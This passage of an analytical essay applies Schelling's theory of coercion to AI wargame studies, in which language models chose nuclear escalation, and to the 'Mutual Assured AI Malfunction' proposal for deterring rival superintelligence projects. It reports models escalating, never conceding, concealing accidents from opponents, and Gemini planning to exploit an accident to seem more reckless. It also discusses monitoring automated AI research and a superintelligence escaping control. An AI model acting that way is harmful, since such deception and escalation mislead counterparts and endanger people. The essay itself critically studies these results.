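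The 30 options included eight concessions, from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them in the 21 games. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times, or 6.9 percent of all choices. Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after only 25 percent of 268 nuclear moves. Payne concludes that the models treated nuclear weapons as tools of compellence more than of deterrence.

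### Testing the claims

That conclusion does not fit Schelling's terms well. Under Payne's rules, the side that chose the higher rung on the escalation ladder took territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' choices. It did not need the opponent's agreement, so taking territory was brute force more than compellence. A side that conceded lost ground and got no assurance that the other would stop, which may be enough to explain why no model tried it. The rules also gave the models a reason to use nuclear weapons, because threats to attack cities had less effect on territory until one side had made a tactical nuclear strike.

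The 25 percent is hard to interpret because the study does not compare it with how often opponents de-escalated after non-nuclear moves. Payne (2026), in *Shall we play a game?*, a feature about the study, applies the figure to tactical nuclear use alone. The study gives a lower figure for tactical use, 18 percent in one place and 14 percent (four retreats in 28 cases) in another.

The accident rule produced two of the three all-out nuclear wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other, and the rule escalated both choices to all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. Claude avoided it partly by luck, because an accident of two steps would have turned its threats against cities into attacks on them.

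Payne presents GPT-5.2's campaign of tactical strikes as a surprise that exploited its reputation for bluffing. But its signal and its choice were the same on that turn, and only the accident made the result more extreme than the signal. In any case, the opponent could not see a signal until the following turn, so signals could build a reputation or warn about later turns but could not change the opponent's move on the same turn.

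Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. Schelling's players both know that the referee is rolling a die, but in these games the opponent saw only a harsher action and took it as deliberate. The models that had accidents never told their opponents, although Payne had prompted them to consider doing so. Gemini planned to exploit one of its accidents because it expected the opponent to think it more reckless than it was. It is also unclear whether the two sides shared a risk of disaster, because the rules counted mutual destruction only if both chose all-out war on the same turn, and every game ended with a winner.

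According to the study's abstract, high mutual credibility accelerated conflict. The evidence is the three games in which a model played a copy of itself. Two Claudes, which rated each other as highly credible, reached the nuclear level by turn 4, and their game ended on turn 7. But two copies of GPT-5.2, also highly credible to each other, played for the full 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. Two Geminis, which did not trust each other's signals, reached the nuclear level soonest, on turn 1. The Claude and GPT-5.2 games also used different scenarios. These three games can't show that credibility speeds up escalation.

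News reports widely quoted another figure from the study, 95 percent, which correctly describes two different results. Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 20 of the 21 games, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21. King's College London's news item *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the figure for signalling in its headline and adds that tactical use was less common, but then quotes Payne using the same figure for tactical use. Both can be true because a game counts towards the tactical figure even if only one side uses a weapon. Counted by side, the table shows signalling in 41 out of 42 cases and tactical use in 32 out of 42. Counted by move, tactical use was rare, with the models using tactical or stronger nuclear weapons 28 times in about 650 choices, excluding moves on the last turn of a game.

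### Why did the models escalate?

One explanation is that the models learned from people like Schelling. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that the best-known books on nuclear strategy, including his, are about threats, commitment and resolve. Writers have said much less about how to end a nuclear war or live with a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while their private doubts rarely appear in training data. Panda and Reddie, who study nuclear crises with wargames, admit that it is very hard to know how models weigh these influences.

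*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) offers some indirect support for this view. It tested whether the cultural associations of another language could make models more restrained, and some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. The difference suggests that something the models learned in training affects their recommendations, although it could also come from how developers trained them to behave in each language.

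League and Dawson (2026), analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect that the games themselves cause AI players to escalate. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, in which AI players set their own goals. The players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Then League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

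League and Dawson ran each version of their game only a few times. The game also differed from Payne's in two ways. Its players began without assigned goals, and they described their moves freely instead of picking from a menu. League and Dawson say they do not know which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying the goals and the type of move separately.

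Payne's own material gives their suspicion some support. He rewarded escalation with territory, and in one scenario he told the models that success required decisive nuclear action. By contrast, *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, reports AI simulations in which escalation often stayed limited and decisive victories were rare. But objectives can't be the whole explanation, because in Payne's scenario about keeping allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 never went beyond signalling, while Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities within 16 turns. Both explanations may be partly right, if a goal of winning leads a model to draw on what it has read about coercion.

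A larger test in August 2026 had no opponent and no score. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to recommend a course of action in 151 written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They asked each model every version of each question five times, which gave about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike raised GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear answers by only 4.2 percentage points.

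This fits the idea that competing to win drives much of the escalation, but a single question also gives a model no chance to escalate step by step. The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A model that played one of Payne's games again might act quite differently, so his 21 games are a small sample even of how the models he tested behave.

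The most direct comparison with people is an older study of weaker models, *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues. It compared 107 national security experts, working in 21 teams, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in a game about a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The experts and models showed no statistically significant difference on about half of the 21 possible actions. In the first of two moves, the models were more willing to escalate, and GPT-3.5 was more willing than the experts to let an AI weapon fire automatically. The second move showed no clear pattern. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. The game had no nuclear options, and neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play the same scenarios as their models, so these studies cannot show whether people would have held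 back where the models did not.

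## Threats against rival AI projects and the stability of a standoff

Coercion works through fear, but fear can also lead a state to attack. "The Dynamics of Mutual Alarm," the sixth chapter of *Arms and Influence*, is about how two countries that both prefer peace could go to war because each thinks the other is about to attack.

Schelling opens with 1914, in a passage that Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation* (2026) reprints. The armies of continental Europe depended on railways and reservists, and once a country had begun to mobilise them, it was hard to stop and also dangerous, because a neighbour might carry on. Preparing for war took the same steps as launching one, so nobody could easily tell a precaution from an attack. For Schelling, the worst confrontation is one in which each side expects to win if it moves first and to lose if it is slow.

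Some illustrative numbers show how this works. Suppose a state values peace at 0, a war it starts at −30, and a war the other side starts at −100, because the first blow would destroy much of its forces. Let *a* be the probability that the other side is about to attack. The state can then expect

waiting: (1 − *a*) × 0 − *a* × 100 = −100*a*

striking first: −30

It strikes once it puts the chance of attack above 30 percent. Suppose it sees only a 10 percent chance that the other side wants war. That alone is no reason to strike. But suppose it also sees a 25 percent chance that an opponent who does not want war has taken fright and will strike anyway. The total is now

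10% + 90% × 25% = 32.5%

and the state attacks an opponent that probably wanted peace. An opponent who can do the same sum has even more reason to take fright.

The 30 percent threshold is a side's loss if it strikes first divided by its loss if it is struck first. If both sides protect their forces well, the victim of a first strike can hit back hard, so a side gains little by striking first. If the loss from striking first rises from 30 to 80, the threshold rises to 80 percent. Vulnerable forces lower the threshold because they are most useful if fired first, and the other side is tempted to destroy them. Strategic stability means that neither side gains by striking first or fears that the other is about to. Schelling concluded from this that weapons able to destroy cities but not the enemy's missiles may be safer than weapons that can destroy missiles.

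### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang applied the logic of nuclear deterrence to AI in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They expect powerful states, above all the United States and China, to threaten to sabotage any rival project that seems about to produce superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after absorbing an attack.

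They expect states to make this threat because a rival that kept control of a superintelligence could dominate everyone else, while a superintelligence that escaped the rival's control could threaten other states' survival. Sabotage would begin with covert interference and could escalate to open attacks, first on AI facilities and eventually on other targets. A state that expects this should not try to win the race outright.

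Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make the standoff safer by agreeing in advance which responses are milder and which more severe, discussing which AI projects they would not tolerate, and accepting inspections. They also want states to avoid shielding AI projects so heavily that rivals see the shielding as a drastic escalation. Their main example of an intolerable project is an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs carry out AI research without human help and design their own successors.

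The pages that set out MAIM cite Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist known for his ladder of escalation, but do not mention Schelling. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, the reply to critics by Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), does not mention him either. The reasoning in both is much like Schelling's, so his conditions for coercion are still a fair test of the proposal.

### Telling a rival to stop

MAIM is a deterrent threat to a state that has not yet automated its AI research, because the state can comply by not starting. But a demand to stop something already under way has a compellent character, as in Schelling's example of overflights (p. 77).

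AI research is already under way. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, argues that AI's help to researchers will grow smoothly. A state that waits until this help seems dangerous will have to tell its rival to stop or go back. A few more overflights may change little, but a few more months of AI research could bring the rival close to what the threat was meant to prevent, so a vague deadline helps the target.

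Giving in would also be conspicuous. Wildeford and Delaney write in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that opponents of a settlement could portray American negotiations under a Chinese threat as weakness or as giving in to blackmail. If the demand is compellent, Sechser's data may be a better guide than the success rates for deterrence. Targets in his cases complied in full about two times in five, though none of the cases involved anything like superintelligence.

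Hendrycks and Khoja call MAIM deterrence throughout, but Schelling would have called it compellence in the case they consider hardest, a rival that is already racing. There they recommend interfering with the rival's project a little at first and then more, to show rising discomfort and a willingness to go further.

### Losing the project either way

Sabotage that destroys a project is brute force in Schelling's sense, since the attacker gets what he wants whatever the victim chooses. Threatening sabotage is coercion, but an unusual kind, because the victim can avoid losing the project only by giving it up. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND made this objection in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. Hendrycks and Khoja quote their argument that a state that halts its AI development loses essentially what it would lose in an attack.

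The objection is easy to put into algebra. Let *V* be the value of the project and *p* the probability of sabotage if the state refuses to stop. Then

refusing: (1 − *p*) × *V*

complying: 0

Unless sabotage is certain to come and certain to work, the state does better to refuse.

One remedy is to demand less. Suppose the state can keep 60 percent of the value by giving up only fully automated research, and trusts that nobody will attack it if it does. Complying is then worth 0.6*V*, so the state should comply if *p* is above 40 percent. MAIM has this advantage when it forbids a recursion but allows other AI development. But MIRI points out that the supposed prize is lasting dominance over every rival. If most of the value lies in winning, and the permitted research is worth only 5 percent of the total, the state should comply only if *p* is above 95 percent.

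MIRI doubts that sabotage could come close to that. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the two tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but did not stop them. MIRI admits the two exercises are a small sample.

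The other remedy is to threaten more than the loss of the project. MIRI thinks states would have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which would turn deterrence by denial (making the forbidden act fail) into deterrence by punishment (making the act not worth doing even if it succeeds). The latter tends to be less stable and more likely to escalate. In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, Manheim (2026) proposes a public agreement to impose losses on any state that breaks an AI treaty that exceed what it gained. In principle, this would make breaking the treaty a net loss, but a state that had won the race might be too strong to punish. Manheim hopes the agreement would also show a future superintelligence what it should do to remedy the breach.

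Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM is useful even if it does not stop a determined state. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also do not expect any state to press on at all costs against such a response. Much of this answer is a defense of sabotage as brute force. Slowing a rival down may be worthwhile, but that does not show that the threat of sabotage would make the rival hold back.

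### Could a rival see the line being crossed?

In Schelling's account of threats, the victim has to know what conduct will bring on the harm, and the threatener has to know when that conduct has occurred. AI research is much harder to judge from outside than a nuclear attack is to detect. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that Hendrycks and colleagues underestimate this difficulty.

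MIRI argues that a model trained to be a better programmer will probably also be better at AI research, so a ban on one would have to cover much of the other. It adds that developers often cannot predict what their next model will be able to do, and can improve it considerably after the main training. Like Schelling's child wading in a little further each time, a state could approach full automation in steps too small to justify an attack. Inspections would help, but MIRI calls that part of the plan circular because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to win inspections, yet they need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

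MIRI also warns that a recursion might move too fast for a rival to notice it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence. They also deny that a red line must be exact. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that threshold by taking down the American power grid. They accept, however, that a line as vague as "AGI", or human-level AI, would not work.

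The power grid is a favourable example, because everyone would notice if it failed. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a later assessment of the arguments on both sides, offers a closer case. NATO countries have never said exactly what would make them shoot down a Russian jet or drone, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew they would never shoot. Vague threats can therefore discourage gradual encroachment without ending it. That may be good enough for a border, where one incursion rarely settles anything, but in an AI race enough small steps could decide the outcome.

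A recent attempt to measure AI research from the inside suggests how hard the monitoring would be. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, sent staff to work at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They spent over eleven weeks there, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 times or 3 times. They guessed that AI had caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

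METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the most informative evidence to remove information that could speed up other developers, so outsiders cannot check it. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure what to make of it. A government that opened its laboratories to reassure a rival would face the same difficulty as Anthropic, because the facts that show how close a project is to automating its research might also help the rival automate its own.

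METR and Anthropic also disagreed in part about a line that Anthropic had drawn for itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Spies could learn more than METR's readers, since they might steal what Anthropic redacted. They might also find it easier to notice that people have stopped directing the research than to measure how fast it is going. But they would not have the developers' cooperation, and a state that waited for full automation before responding might respond very late.

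### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Wildeford and Delaney think the United States could deter the sabotage itself. They note that the United States declared in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, especially if they were unsure that domination was coming. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats the RAND critique's argument that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Governments also regard training an AI model as normal business and a missile attack on a data centre as outrageous.

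Hendrycks and Khoja expect that last attitude to change, as attitudes to nuclear weapons did, since MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also think critics rely too much on the nuclear comparison. Under MAD, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM it threatens to disable a rival's project before it is finished, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear program. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore think sabotage can deter even if the victim never learns who was responsible.

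Iran is a useful precedent for the willingness to attack a rival's project, but a poor one for attacking a rival as strong as China or the United States. Anonymous sabotage also fits Schelling's conditions poorly. A developer whose systems keep failing for no clear reason may not realise that anyone is making a demand, let alone what the demand is, and may respond only by improving its security.

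Open but limited attacks would send a clearer message. MIRI accepts that escalating step by step could help a state prove its determination. A government unwilling to start a war over a data centre might still take a small step that risked one, and Schelling thought nuclear powers could make this kind of threat believable. Governments have so far shown little sign of doing this over AI. Gunitsky (2026) reports in *We're all going to die?* that China's state security minister wrote in September 2026 that American AI poses serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. That shows concern at a high level, but it is not a threat of sabotage.

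Delaney has put numbers on the whole argument. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China will take action that delays American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplied together,

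0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%

The 25 percent figure is a personal judgement. It includes cases in which deterrence failed and China had to carry out its threat, because Delaney's second step counts attacks that delay American AI.

### A hair trigger or a stable balance?

A state that gives up its bid also needs to believe that its rival will leave it alone afterwards. Under MAIM, the rival would have to promise both to stop the sabotage and not to use the pause to win the race itself. Delaney doubts that the United States could make a binding promise not to use overwhelming power against China, because once it had that power nobody could make it keep the promise. He mentions that American AI systems could be trained to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but thinks Washington may be unwilling to accept that limit. An offer by China to slow its AI development would be easier to believe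 if inspectors could check it.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to distrust each other and to accept limits only if they can detect and stop violations. They argue that the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to build the inspection system this requires. Until that system exists, however, MAIM requires states to leave their AI projects exposed, so even a state that complies is open to attack.

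The RAND critique warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other's research almost to the point of paranoia. The decision to strike first depends on how likely the rival seems to win. Suppose a state would lose 30 units of value by sabotaging a rival and 100 by letting the rival win the race. It should then sabotage the rival if it puts the rival's chance of winning above 30 percent. If one adviser estimates that chance at 15 percent and another at 45, the decision depends on which adviser the leaders believe. A state that thinks it can finish before anyone stops it also has a reason to hurry.

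Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. In his account, peace in the Cold War depended on each side's ability to retaliate after a first strike, which made such a strike pointless. MAIM instead keeps the most valuable targets vulnerable and relies on each side's readiness to hit them first. The comparison is not exact, because sabotaging an AI project would leave the victim's nuclear weapons intact. Fear of those weapons should raise the cost of attacking well above 30, which would also raise the threshold.

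Two of RAND's objections are hard to reconcile. If nobody would dare to carry out the threat, it can hardly put the world on a hair trigger. Both objections could still be right at different times, if leaders dismissed the threat for years and then panicked when a rival seemed close to success.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence would create the dangers critics blame on MAIM. States would fear each other's projects, and might attack on poor intelligence, even if nobody had proposed MAIM. This is a good reply to the complaint about paranoia, but it does less to justify the advice against heavy protection, the part of MAIM that conflicts most with Schelling's reasoning about vulnerable forces.

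RAND authors have since proposed the opposite approach. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and wants the United States to disperse, conceal and harden its own. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment would give one side complete dominance. METR later found that progress at one company had roughly doubled in speed, which makes a long transition somewhat less likely but does not show that anyone is about to pull far ahead. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also takes its model from the Cold War. It proposes making the American AI industry better able to withstand attack and preparing defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, without trying either to win the race or to slow it.

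Protecting AI projects would make sabotage less tempting, but the transition could be dangerous, because a rival that expects to lose its chance to interfere may act while it still can. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secretive and heavily protected race would cause panic. Mazarr's plan is open to this criticism, because he wants to know more about Chinese AI while hiding parts of America's. If both countries did the same, each would know less about the other. A state could instead protect its facilities and still let inspectors in, although Anthropic's redactions suggest that developers would resist showing them much.
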